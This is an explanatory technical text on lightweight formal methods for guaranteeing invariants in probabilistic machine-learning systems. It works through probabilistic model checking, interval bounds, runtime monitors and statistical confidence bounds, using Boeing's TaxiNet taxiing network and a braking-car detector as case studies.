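# Lightweight formal methods for guaranteeing invariants in probabilistic machine-learning models

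## Invariants, randomness and the kinds of guarantee

Formal methods use mathematical reasoning to establish facts about a computer system, whereas testing checks only some cases. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how chip makers and aircraft manufacturers already rely on them. Machine-learning models are harder to analyze this way because nobody writes their rules by hand, and many behave randomly and can give different answers to the same question. Lightweight formal methods for these models therefore aim for less than a proof that the model is correct. An engineer picks one important condition and works out how strong a guarantee they can give that it will hold.

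That condition is usually an invariant, meaning that it must hold in every state the system reaches. For example, "the robot is at least one metre from any person" is an invariant, but "the robot eventually reaches its dock" is not, because no single state can violate it. For an ordinary program, the standard proof of an invariant shows that the condition holds at the start and that no step can take the program from a state where it holds to one where it fails. If a counter starts at 0 and every step adds 2, the counter is always even.

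Randomness spoils the second part of that proof. If a step can break the condition with some small probability, "does the invariant hold?" has the answer no, and the useful question becomes how likely a failure is, over how long a run. Small probabilities add up faster than most people expect. Take a system that breaks its invariant with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

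1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

A component that works 99.9% of the time will more likely than not break its invariant within 1,000 steps. Keeping the risk for the whole run to 1% would require a failure chance of about 0.001% per step.

The figure of 0.63 assumes that steps fail independently. Suppose instead that one deployment in 1,000 has a hidden defect that breaks the invariant at every step. Each step still fails with probability 0.001, but the chance of a failure somewhere in the run is now also 0.001. Without any assumption about dependence, we can conclude only that the risk for the run is at most the sum of the risks per step, which is uninformative here because that sum is 1.

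### Where the randomness enters

The source of randomness largely determines how failures depend on one another. Randomness can enter a machine-learning system in four places.

The model's inputs may be random. A deterministic network that reads camera images can still fail unpredictably because light, dirt and sensor noise vary between images. A guarantee about such a network must either hold for every input in a stated set or rely on an assumption about how often different inputs occur.

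The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may also be random. Some networks have a probability distribution over each weight instead of a fixed value. If the system draws the weights once and keeps them, a bad draw lasts for the whole run, like the hidden defect in the last example. If it draws new weights for every prediction, the failures are more like independent coin tosses.

Randomness also enters when outputs are sampled. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and software uses these probabilities to draw one token at random. The softmax, the function that usually turns the model's scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. In principle, then, the bare model can produce any text, so a guarantee that some text will never appear has to come from something added around the model.

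Finally, the environment is random. Examples include gusts of wind, other drivers, and the web page a software agent receives after a request. Unlike a stream of random inputs, the environment responds to what the model does. A steering error moves the vehicle, which changes the camera's next image and therefore the next steering command. Errors can cluster or cancel out, and which of these happens cannot be predicted from the model's accuracy alone, so the analysis has to include the loop between model and environment.

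### What "lightweight" gives up

The lightweight approach dates from the 1990s, when Jackson and Wing, in *Lightweight formal methods*, objected to how their colleagues practised formal specification, the writing of a system's requirements in mathematical language. (*Towards Classification of Lightweight Formal Methods* (2018) dates the article to 1996.) They objected mostly to the cost. Decades of experience with interactive theorem proving, in which a person guides software through a proof, had shown that a proof usually costs about ten times as much as the specification, and the specification alone was often more than a project could afford. They thought that outside safety-critical work, full verification was too expensive and the realistic goal was to catch errors early.

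Jackson and Wing's remedy was to make formal methods partial in four ways. The specification language should be small enough for tools to analyse automatically, even if it can then express less. The model should include only the details whose risks justify the effort of formalising them. The analysis should aim to find errors reliably, even if it can then no longer find proofs. Finally, because one partial specification is not enough for a large system, engineers have to compose several, and Jackson and Wing admitted that nobody understood well how to do this.

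Analysis without proof can still find more errors than testing. Jackson and Wing argue that testing's tendency to miss bugs that are present is a worse fault than the one people usually criticize, its inability to show that bugs are absent. A tool that works through every state of a simplified model covers vastly more cases than a test suite, so it finds more of these bugs, even if a clean result proves little about the real system.

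The programme produced tools such as Alloy, a specification language presented in *A Micromodularity Mechanism* (2001). Its designers kept it unusually small so that software could analyse it automatically. *Formal methods for verification and validation of partial specifications* (1998) describes a use of lightweight formal methods in safety-critical work, where outside reviewers had to analyse incomplete specifications quickly and had no say in how the developers had written them. *Towards Classification of Lightweight Formal Methods* notes that cost-benefit analysis of formal methods is extremely difficult, so it is hard to say whether the lightweight version is worth its cost.

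In practice, a lightweight method gives up at least one of three things: coverage of the whole system, a full specification, or certainty. With machine learning, it has to give up the full specification first, because nobody can write down in logic what it means to drive well or answer helpfully, though people can write down properties such as "no collision" or "the output parses".

Formal methods have a stricter tradition on certainty than Jackson and Wing's article suggests. Urban and Miné hold that every formal method should be sound, meaning that whatever the tool establishes about a program is true of the program's actual executions. They also explain that, by Rice's theorem, no tool can decide correctly for every program whether its executions have a given property. A sound tool must therefore rely on some human help, handle only some programs, or sometimes give no answer or raise a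 false alarm. Bounded model checking instead gives up soundness by examining only executions up to a fixed length, so it can find early errors but cannot prove the absence of later ones.

The two positions can be reconciled, because a sound claim may cover only one component, one property, or a simplified model of the system. Most problems arise when someone quotes such a claim as if it covered the whole system.

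### Model checking, with three states

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a system with random behavior satisfies a property written in logic. The first algorithms date from the 1980s. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) names PRISM and Storm among the mature general-purpose tools and lists uses ranging from wireless protocols to a safety analysis comparing two airbag system designs.

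The simplest model is a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them at each discrete time step. For example, a delivery robot might have three states, *moving*, *docked* and *collided*. At each step, a moving robot keeps moving with probability 0.9, docks with probability 0.099 and collides with probability 0.001. Once docked or collided, it stays that way. The model assumes that the next step depends only on the present state. This is a strong assumption, because past use wears down a real robot's wheels and can change these probabilities.

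PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic, is a language for statements about such chains, for instance that the robot collides within 100 steps with probability at most 0.01. Its central operator compares a probability with a threshold. The formula

P≤0.01 [ F collided ]

means that the probability of ever reaching *collided* is at most 0.01. (F stands for "finally", or at some point in the future.) It is the invariant "never collided" turned inside out, for it is equivalent to saying that the robot avoids collision forever with probability at least 0.99.

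The solution follows a recipe that Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, set out for chains of any finite size. The algorithm begins by finding the states whose answer is obvious from the arrows alone. From *collided* the probability of reaching *collided* is 1, and from *docked* it is 0, since no path leads there. Each remaining state gets an unknown and one linear equation, which sets its value equal to the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. The robot has one such state. Writing x for the collision probability from *moving*,

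x = 0.9·x + 0.001·1 + 0.099·0,

so 0.1·x = 0.001 and x = 0.01. The property holds, with nothing to spare.

With a deadline of h steps, the probability of reaching the target is the weighted average of the successors' probabilities of reaching it within h − 1 steps, according to lecture slides from RWTH Aachen's *Advanced model checking*. For the robot, x₀ = 0 and xₕ = 0.9·xₕ₋₁ + 0.001, which gives a probability of about 0.0065 after ten steps.

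The same recursion is also commonly used to solve the problem without a deadline, by running it until the numbers stop changing. Here the result approaches 0.01 from below. An analyst who stopped after ten rounds would get 0.0065 and might approve a limit of 0.007 that the robot in fact exceeds. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) lists several variants of the algorithm that address such accuracy and convergence problems, including interval iteration and sound value iteration.

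Someone usually chooses what the robot does, but a plain Markov chain cannot represent that choice. A Markov decision process (MDP) can, because in each state an action, chosen by an agent or left open to the worst case, selects the transition probabilities. Suppose the numbers above are for driving fast, and that when driving slowly the robot keeps moving with probability 0.95, docks with probability 0.0498 and collides with probability 0.0002. Its overall collision risk when driving slowly is then 0.0002/0.05 = 0.004, so the MDP has a minimum collision risk of 0.004 and a maximum of 0.01. If the designer controls the speed, the minimum applies, and the calculation also yields the policy that achieves it. If a customer or a learned component that nobody has analysed controls the speed, only the maximum is safe to quote.

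Both models assume that the probabilities are known exactly, which they rarely are. An interval MDP instead gives a range for each transition probability. For fast driving, for example, the probability per step might lie in [0.0005, 0.002] for a collision, [0.07, 0.12] for docking and [0.88, 0.92] for moving on. Suilen and colleagues describe the analysis as a game against an adversary, usually called nature, that picks the worst probabilities the intervals allow.

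Finding that worst case takes only sorting and subtraction. Each successor starts at its lower bound. These bounds add up to 0.9505, which leaves 0.0495 of probability to distribute, starting with the worst successor. *Collided* rises to its limit of 0.002, then *moving* to 0.92, and the remaining 0.008 goes to *docked*, which ends at 0.078. This gives a worst-case collision risk of 0.002/0.08 = 0.025. Distributing the probability in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.0005/0.12, or about 0.0042. The threshold of 0.01 lies between the two, so the right verdict is "unknown", although the single-number model had returned a pass.

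Nature in this game may pick a different worst case for every pair of state and action. This keeps the amount of computation low, but it can be too pessimistic. If one hidden cause, such as a wet floor, sets all the probabilities, some of the combinations that nature can pick are impossible.

The main difficulty with model checking is the number of states. Kwiatkowska and Parker report that the running time for PCTL on Markov chains is polynomial in the number of states, but ten variables with ten values each already produce ten billion states. Analysts have handled larger models when the structure was regular. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a study of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had over 10^10 states. A neural network that reads images has no such regularity. The analyst has to replace the real system with an abstraction, a smaller model that usually groups many real states into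 one, or use statistical model checking, which simulates many runs and estimates the probability from them. The checker's result holds for the model, but not necessarily for the real system. If the robot's true collision rate per step is 0.005, the robot is dangerous even though the equation above is correct for the model.

### Abstract interpretation, with one neuron

An abstraction can also replace numbers instead of states. Abstract interpretation runs a computation on sets of values, such as intervals, so that the result contains every output the original computation could produce. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in the late 1970s for ordinary programs. Its best-known tool in aviation, Astrée, checks C programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms, according to Urban and Miné.

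Suppose a single artificial neuron computes ReLU(2·x₁ − x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let x₁ lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ anywhere in [0, 0.3]. Then 2·x₁ lies in [0.8, 1.2]. Subtracting the largest x₂ from the smallest 2·x₁ gives the minimum difference, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and subtracting the smallest x₂ from the largest 2·x₁ gives the maximum, 1.2 − 0 = 1.2. The interval [0.5, 1.2] contains no negative numbers, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. This one pass proves the invariant "the output stays below 1.5" for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

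The answer here is exact, but in general it is an over-approximation, a set that contains all the real outputs and possibly some values that can never occur. For example, suppose another layer subtracts 2·x₁ from the neuron's output. Interval arithmetic subtracts [0.8, 1.2] from [0.5, 1.2] and returns [−0.7, 0.4]. But on these inputs the neuron's output is 2·x₁ − x₂, so the final result is −x₂, which always lies in [−0.3, 0]. The computed interval is too wide because interval arithmetic does not track that both terms contain the same x₁. An engineer who wants to prove that the result never exceeds 0.1 gets a false alarm, because the analysis cannot confirm the property even though it is true.

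The interval contains all the network's actual outputs and may contain other values too. If it lies inside the safe range, so do the outputs. If it extends outside, the result doesn't show whether the network is unsafe or the analysis is too imprecise. This imprecision tends to grow from layer to layer. Sets that track how variables relate are more precise but take more computation. A proof about real numbers may also fail to hold on a computer that rounds every result, and Urban and Miné count this among the limits that a tool's makers must state openly.

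The neuron example can be extended to give a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose 99.9% of the inputs that occur in use fall inside the box [0.4, 0.6] × [0, 0.3]. Then the invariant holds for at least 99.9% of those inputs, because the analysis covered the whole box. This is true even if the invariant fails for every input outside it.

### Monitors, which work while the system runs

Model checking and abstract interpretation are applied before a system runs, while a runtime monitor is a program that watches the system as it runs and raises an alarm or intervenes when a condition is violated or predicted to be. A monitor doesn't require analysis of the network's internals, so it is attractive for models too large to analyse. On its own, it gives no information about future runs.

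For the robot that must stay at least one metre from people, the simplest monitor reads the distance sensor and raises an alarm when the reading drops below one metre. This is detection, which suits invariants well because a violation occurs in a specific state at a specific moment, and the alarm is correct whenever the sensor is. Detection cannot keep the invariant, because the alarm comes only after the violation, but it can limit the damage by stopping the robot or calling a person.

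A predicting monitor raises the alarm earlier than a detecting one. If a person stands three metres ahead and the robot approaches at one metre per second, the robot will reach the one-metre limit in two seconds unless it turns or the person moves. The forecast can be wrong, so a predicting monitor can raise false alarms or miss violations even when its sensors are accurate, unlike a detecting monitor. Any guarantee therefore has to be about how often the forecasts fail. Conformal prediction can provide such a guarantee by using errors on held-out data to set a margin around predictions, so that a chosen share of future cases falls inside it.

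To prevent a violation, a monitor needs a good forecast, enough time to act on it, and a safe action to take. If the robot needs 2.5 metres to brake, the monitor must start the braking when the person is still at least 3.5 metres away; at three metres, even a perfect forecast comes too late. A shield is a preventive runtime monitor that blocks or replaces actions it has computed to be too risky. Unlike passive monitoring, prevention makes the robot slower or worse at its job whenever the monitor intervenes needlessly.

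### Four kinds of guarantee

People use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. We distinguish four kinds below, using the robot's figures as examples where they apply.

| Kind of guarantee | Typical claim | What can make it false in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty by construction | No run violates the invariant | An error in the proof, the code or the stated assumptions |
| Sound probability interval | The collision probability lies between 0.0041 and 0.025 | A model that does not match the real system |
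| Statistical bound with stated confidence | With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 0.001 | An unlucky sample, or conditions in use that differ from those in the test |
| Measured rate, no guarantee | 2 failures in 1,000 trials | Nothing, as a record of the trials; as a forecast, almost anything |

A system can make random choices and still guarantee an invariant with certainty by construction, as long as every option it can choose is allowed. For example, if a filter removes every forbidden action before the random draw, the system can't choose one, whatever the probabilities of the remaining actions.

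A bound is sound if it is certain to contain the true value, given the stated model and assumptions. Rounding can break soundness. The robot's best case was 0.00416…, so a lower bound must be rounded down to 0.0041, because 0.0042 would exceed the true value. A sound interval can still be useless, since "between 0 and 1" is sound for any probability.

A statistical guarantee holds with a stated confidence because it rests on random samples. One common form is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, under which an estimate is within a chosen error of the truth with a chosen confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, gives a number of independent trials that is enough for this. Estimating a failure rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 trials, and tightening the error to 0.001 takes about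 1.8 million, because cutting the error tenfold multiplies the number of trials by a hundred.

An analysis can combine several kinds of guarantee, but its result is only as strong as the weakest one. For example, analysing an interval MDP gives sound bounds if the intervals contain the true probabilities. If an engineer estimated those intervals from data, the final guarantee is statistical, even if the algorithm that computed the bounds is exact.

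### From failures counted to a bound

A measured rate can be turned into a statistical bound without more trials, so there is seldom a good reason to report the rate alone. The usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Suppose n independent trials, all with the same unknown failure probability p, produce k failures. For any value of p, the binomial formula gives the probability of seeing k or fewer failures. The upper end of the interval is the value of p at which that probability falls to a chosen small level, and any larger p would make so few failures even less likely. The lower end is the value of p at which the probability of k or more failures equals the same small level. A two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% at each end.

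For 2 failures in 1,000 trials, this gives an interval of roughly 0.0002 to 0.0072, so the measured rate of 0.2% is compatible with true rates that differ by a factor of about thirty. Because the method uses the binomial distribution directly rather than a normal approximation, the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time for any n and any p, though it tends to be wider than necessary.

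When there are no failures, the formula simplifies. If the failure rate is p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. This result is called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure (exactly 2,995), and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. The rule gives a one-sided bound; the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is nearer 3.7/n.

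The rule of three requires only 3,000 trials, compared with 1.8 million for Hoeffding's inequality, but the two methods give different guarantees. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true failure rate, including rates near one half, where chance variation is greatest. The rule of three applies only if no failures occur, and it gives only an upper bound on the failure rate.

The 95% confidence level means that if the failure rate were 0.001 or higher, a batch of 3,000 trials would have no failures at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.001. The 5% bound no longer holds if a team retrains its model after every failure and repeats the test until a batch has no failures. It also may not hold if the trials are near-copies of one another or the test conditions are gentler than the conditions of use.

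Clopper-Pearson intervals can also bound the transition probabilities in an interval MDP. An engineer counts how often each transition occurs in logged data and computes an interval around each frequency. The overall confidence must cover all the intervals at once, because one wrong interval can invalidate the result. With ten transitions, each interval needs 99.5% confidence for the whole model to reach 95%. Raising the confidence widens each interval, and so widens the final answer, unless the engineer collects more data.

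This sort of counting is impractical for rare catastrophes. According to the training company Sassofia (2024), CS-25, the European airworthiness standard for large aeroplanes, limits the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that such a figure starts from a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems together, which is then divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. By the rule of three, supporting a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying continuously would need some 340,000 years, and any change to the software would restart the count.

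## A taxiing aircraft steered by a camera network

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to help aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a photograph from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centre line, in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and that line, in degrees). A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft, and the camera then takes the next photograph from the new position.

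Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how likely this loop is to break either of two invariants. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because beyond that it has left the taxiway. Its heading error must also stay within 35 degrees, because the aircraft is hard to manoeuvre from a larger angle.

### Replacing the camera and the network

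TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, so each input consists of 216,000 numbers, which is already a lot for a verification tool. A worse problem is that abstract interpretation would need an input set containing every image the camera could take from a given position, in any light and weather and with any dirt on the lens, and nobody knows how to write that set down. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that closed-loop safety proofs exist for systems with a few sensor readings (the collision-avoidance controller in the next section is one) but become intractable with images.

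The model therefore leaves out the camera and the network. The controller receives only an estimate, so the analysis requires the frequency of each estimate at each aircraft position. An engineer can measure these frequencies by running the network on labelled images, without examining its internals. The size of the model doesn't depend on the size of the network.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

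The model is discrete. It divides the 16 metres of allowed positions into five bands of 3.2 metres (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and the allowed headings into three bands of about 23 degrees (pointing left, straight and right). This gives 15 combinations of position and heading, plus error states for leaving the taxiway and for turning too far. A few extra variables record the current estimates, the chosen action and the number of steps so far. The model does not include speed.

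Next they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted how often each true band led to each estimated band. A table of such counts is called a confusion matrix. Dividing each count by its row total turns the row into probabilities. For example, the aircraft was pointing straight in 7,035 images and TaxiNet's estimate was "straight" in 4,748 of them, which gives 0.675. These are the results for heading:

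| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.304 | 0.675 | 0.021 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.107 | 0.377 | 0.516 |

TaxiNet is far better at recognising a left heading than a right one, perhaps because of where the camera is mounted. Overall, it picked the correct band for 70% of headings and 62% of positions. It confused the two sides of the taxiway in only 8 of the 7,024 images taken away from the centre.

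The controller and the aircraft's dynamics are simple lookup tables. For example, if the estimate is "centre, pointing left", the controller turns right. If the aircraft is actually in the centre and pointing straight, that turn takes it into the right-hand band, pointing right. Both tables are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the estimates. The probability of that mistaken right turn is the sum of the probabilities of all the estimates that lead to it. The largest is for a correct position and a wrong heading, 0.842 × 0.304 ≈ 0.256, and the others bring the total to 0.266. Multiplying the two numbers treats position and heading errors in the same image as independent, an assumption the team made to keep the model simple.

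Doing this for every state produces a Markov chain, from which PRISM can compute the two failure probabilities. In PCTL the queries are P=? [F cte = −1] and P=? [F he = −1], where −1 marks the error state for the cross-track error (cte) or the heading error (he). Păsăreanu and colleagues published the results as curves, along with the code for the model, which is small enough to solve by hand for short runs. An aircraft that starts in the centre, pointing straight, has a probability of about 0.009 of leaving the taxiway within three moves and 0.017 of turning too far. These probabilities rise to 0.071 and 0.086 after nine moves, and to about a fifth and a quarter after 29, so nearly half of all runs break one of the invariants by then. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop to compute one of these probabilities for the 29-move horizon.

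These figures are very poor for an aircraft, but they come from a crude model of an early prototype. Păsăreanu and colleagues argue that a short horizon is enough because the system only steers between nearby waypoints. They also report that Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities, and was retraining the network in response to the confusion matrices.

In the chain, almost all of the three-move risk of leaving the taxiway comes from one path. The aircraft wrongly turns right from the centre (0.266), continues straight when it should turn back (0.199), and then does so again from the far-right band (0.172). The probability of this path is the product, 0.0091. The mirror-image path on the left is much less likely because TaxiNet seldom misses a left heading. A developer who saw only the overall accuracy would not know that the network needs to improve on right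 headings.

The team borrowed from DeepDECS the idea of replacing perception with a probabilistic map. DeepDECS also designs the controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) combines verification of the network with a search for a controller that meets its requirements despite the network's errors. The controller's actions become choices in an MDP. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that DeepDECS does not compute confidence intervals, so its controllers are correct by construction only if the measured error rates are right.

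### Confidence intervals on the matrix

The entries in a confusion matrix are only measured rates, so the team used FACT, a model checker that accepts counts instead of probabilities, to get a statistical bound. FACT replaces each probability with an unknown and derives a formula for the failure probability in these unknowns. It then computes a confidence interval for each unknown from the counts and finds the smallest and largest values the formula can take within those intervals.

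Errors in the entries compound along a path. If each of the three true probabilities on the path above were 10% higher than its entry, the true risk would be about a third higher, since 1.1³ ≈ 1.33. The data are also thinnest in the outer bands, where they matter most because the aircraft leaves the taxiway from there. The data set has 398 images from the far left and 629 from the far right, compared with 4,084 from the centre.

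None of the 398 far-left images produced an estimate to the right of the centre, so the chain gives that mistake a probability of zero. By the rule of three, however, its true rate could be as high as 0.75%. FACT can include such transitions as unknowns with zero observations, but this raised the time for one small query from 6 seconds to 141, and other queries gave no result. The team therefore left these transitions out, after checking that this barely changed the interval for the small query.

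Even then, FACT could not analyze more than three moves within two hours, so the statistical guarantee covers about a tenth of the horizon that PRISM handled almost instantly. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the published intervals lie between 0 and 0.04 for the probability of leaving the taxiway and between 0 and 0.06 for the probability of turning too far.

### A guard that rejects images

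The team also added a runtime monitor, which they call a run-time guard, to reject images for which TaxiNet's estimate is probably wrong. They ran the network on a separate set of 5,554 images and used decision trees to find patterns of neuron values that occurred only when the estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such rule has eight conditions and matched 755 images, all with errors this large. The check adds little computation at run time, because the network has to compute these neuron values anyway.

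When the guard rejects an image, the camera takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system hands control to a fail-safe, such as the pilot. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the guard rejected 17.9% of images in the main data set. On the remaining images, accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading.

The effect on safety is larger than these gains, because leaving the taxiway takes several errors in a row and each is now less likely. Solving the published code for three moves, as before, gives a probability of leaving the taxiway that falls from 0.0091 to 0.0040 and a probability of turning too far that falls from 0.0171 to 0.0076.

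In the model, rejecting photographs barely reduces availability, but this result depends on optimistic assumptions. The camera takes 1.22 photographs per step on average, and the probability of ten rejections in a row, after which the system hands over to the pilot, is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. The model assumes that the aircraft does not move while the camera tries again, and that the chance of rejection is the same in every state, although in the data it was 5% for left headings and 21% for straight ones. It also assumes that rejections are independent, but if low sun caused the first one, it will probably cause the next nine as well. In the extreme case where all ten attempts always share the same outcome, the system hands over to the pilot in 17.9% of steps.

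### When errors come together

The whole analysis assumes that errors in successive frames are independent given the aircraft's current state, because the chain draws each new estimate using only that state. This is doubtful for a camera, since consecutive frames share the same light and lens and nearly the same view of the ground.

For example, if a detector misses an object 10% of the time and its misses are independent, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.001. If the misses are fully correlated, the probability is 0.1, a hundred times higher, although the confusion matrix is the same. For the path off the taxiway, we can conclude from the matrix alone only that the probability is between 0 and 0.172, the smallest of the three factors. The figure of 0.0091 depends on assuming independence.

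Correlation can also be harmless. A constant error in the estimated position may just make the aircraft follow a line slightly to one side of the centre.

Engineers can test the assumption by comparing how often a miss follows another miss with how often misses occur overall. They need recordings of whole runs to do this, because a shuffled set of labelled images, however large, doesn't show which misses were consecutive. If the detector misses 10% of the time on average but 60% of the time after a miss, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Adding the previous error to the state fixes the problem, but it makes the model larger and leaves fewer images for each row of the matrix.

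Another remedy is to find the shared cause of the errors and model it explicitly. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading band correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. If half of all runs take place in bright conditions and half in dark, treating heading errors as independent draws at the average rate gives a probability of 0.021 for three consecutive errors. Keeping the light fixed during each run raises it to 0.049.

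They then built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and computed the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line in 40 steps. The figures are for the worst starting distribution in which the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight with probability at least 0.9.

| Light during the run | Probability of error |
| --- | --- |
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
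| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at every step ("pooled") | 0.307 |

The pooled row uses the original method, with one confusion matrix for all lighting conditions. Its figure happens to be close to 0.29, the average for an even mix of bright and dark runs. A run can fail only once, so over a long enough horizon, concentrating the errors in the dark runs need not increase the total number of failures. But the pooled figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in bright light, and little more than half the true figure for one that taxis in the dark.

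### When the images are not representative

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis needs a representative data set and a distribution of images that does not change over time. Based on the table above, if Boeing had supplied only bright images, the analysis would have given a risk of 0.030 for an aircraft whose risk in the dark is 0.551. Confidence intervals would not have helped, because additional bright images would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

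Splitting the data by condition helps if someone knows which conditions matter and has enough images of each. Watson and colleagues also give a rule for when the order of conditions is unknown. Suppose that, from any starting distribution in some set, every condition has an error probability of at most ε per segment, and that the distribution of an aircraft that survives the segment is still in that set. Then the risk over k segments is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, whatever order the conditions occur in. With ε = 0.02 and ten segments, the bound is 0.18. The rule is sound but not tight, and it still assumes that errors within each condition are independent. Preparing the segments for TaxiNet takes about 80 seconds.

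If conditions change during use, the team can update the network, but the old confusion matrix no longer describes it. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to this case by measuring the updated network's uncertainty and using the measurements to compute a new controller. The new guarantee again depends on the data used for those measurements.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) avoids both problems by dropping probabilities, so it needs neither a representative data set nor independent errors. Its analysis of the TaxiNet system allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and derives conditions on them that are sufficient to keep the aircraft safe. But as Watson and colleagues observe, approaches like this don't measure how safe the system is when the network fails to meet the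 conditions. A network with TaxiNet's accuracy will often fail to meet them.

### Conservative models for a braking car

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, raise a different objection to the TaxiNet analysis. Confidence intervals account for the limited number of images, but not for the width of the bands. A network may do well in the middle of a 3.2-metre band and badly at its edge, but the matrix records only the average over the positions in the images. An aircraft that spends most of its time near the edge will then have a higher error rate than the model allows.

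Their solution is an interval MDP whose intervals are wide enough to cover both problems. They developed it for a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes when an object detector reports it. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin, with the confidence level adjusted for the number of bins.
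3. Fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to all the data, measure how much it rises or falls across each bin, and extend the interval by that amount at both ends.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with at least the chosen confidence, the true probability of avoiding a collision lies between the minimum and maximum that PRISM computes for the resulting model. The proof needs a conservative model of the car and its controller, which standard techniques can provide. It also assumes that the fitted curve does not understate how much the detection probability varies within a bin. They say this unproved assumption largely held in their experiments, and they leave its theory to future work.

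The first experiment used a synthetic detector whose behaviour was known. Its detection probability was 50% at 35 metres and higher at shorter distances, and the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The full method's intervals contained the true safety probability at every bin width. Without the third step, the intervals contained it only when the bins were very small, as did those from a baseline that used plain measured rates.

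The second experiment used YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The team built the models from 181,000 images collected over 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed 330 times. This puts the true collision probability between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence. The intervals from the full method covered that range at every bin width, while those from the plain measured rates never did. The crash rate is too high for deployment, but the experiment still tests whether the bounds are valid.

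Cleaveland and colleagues call their bounds "quite conservative" for larger bins. For example, the synthetic detector's true detection probability falls from 0.56 to 0.44 across a bin from 32.5 to 37.5 metres, with an average of 0.5. Even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the method extends that average by 0.12 in both directions, so the model allows anything from 0.38 to 0.62, a range twice as wide as the true one. One-metre bins would shrink the allowed range to between 0.475 and 0.525. But each bin would hold a fifth of the images, so its confidence interval would be more than twice as wide, and PRISM would have to check a larger model.

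The method does not solve the problem of correlated errors. Suppose that a detector's interval for missing an object is 0.05 to 0.15. The method's worst-case probability of three misses in a row is then 0.15³, or about 0.003, but if misses were fully correlated and occurred at an average rate of 0.1, the probability would be 0.1. Correlation also affects the intervals themselves. In the CARLA data, each run contributed roughly nine images to a five-metre bin. If the detector's results are always the same for those images, the bin contains 500 independent trials instead of about 4,300, and its interval should be about three times as wide. The CARLA test runs included whatever correlation the simulator produces, and the bounds still held. That is reassuring for this set-up, but the bounds may have held only because the intervals were wide enough to cover the error.

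### Aviation guidance

Păsăreanu and colleagues present their analysis as a possible step towards the quantitative evaluation that future certification of AI will need. The guidance they cite is a 2021 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which the agency describes as the "first usable guidance" for its lowest level of machine-learning applications.

The method falls far short of existing aviation targets. If regulators classed leaving the taxiway as catastrophic, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour from the previous section would apply. When a mistake never appears in a row of 398 images, that is not enough to show that it is rarer than 1 in 200. At present the method is more useful for comparing two versions of a network, or for finding which of a network's errors lead the aircraft off the taxiway.

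## A collision-avoidance controller with proven output bounds

The TaxiNet analysis replaced the network with a table of its measured errors, because nobody can describe every image a camera might take. When a network's input is only a few numbers, a verifier can check the network itself on every possible input. Aircraft collision avoidance is a common test case.

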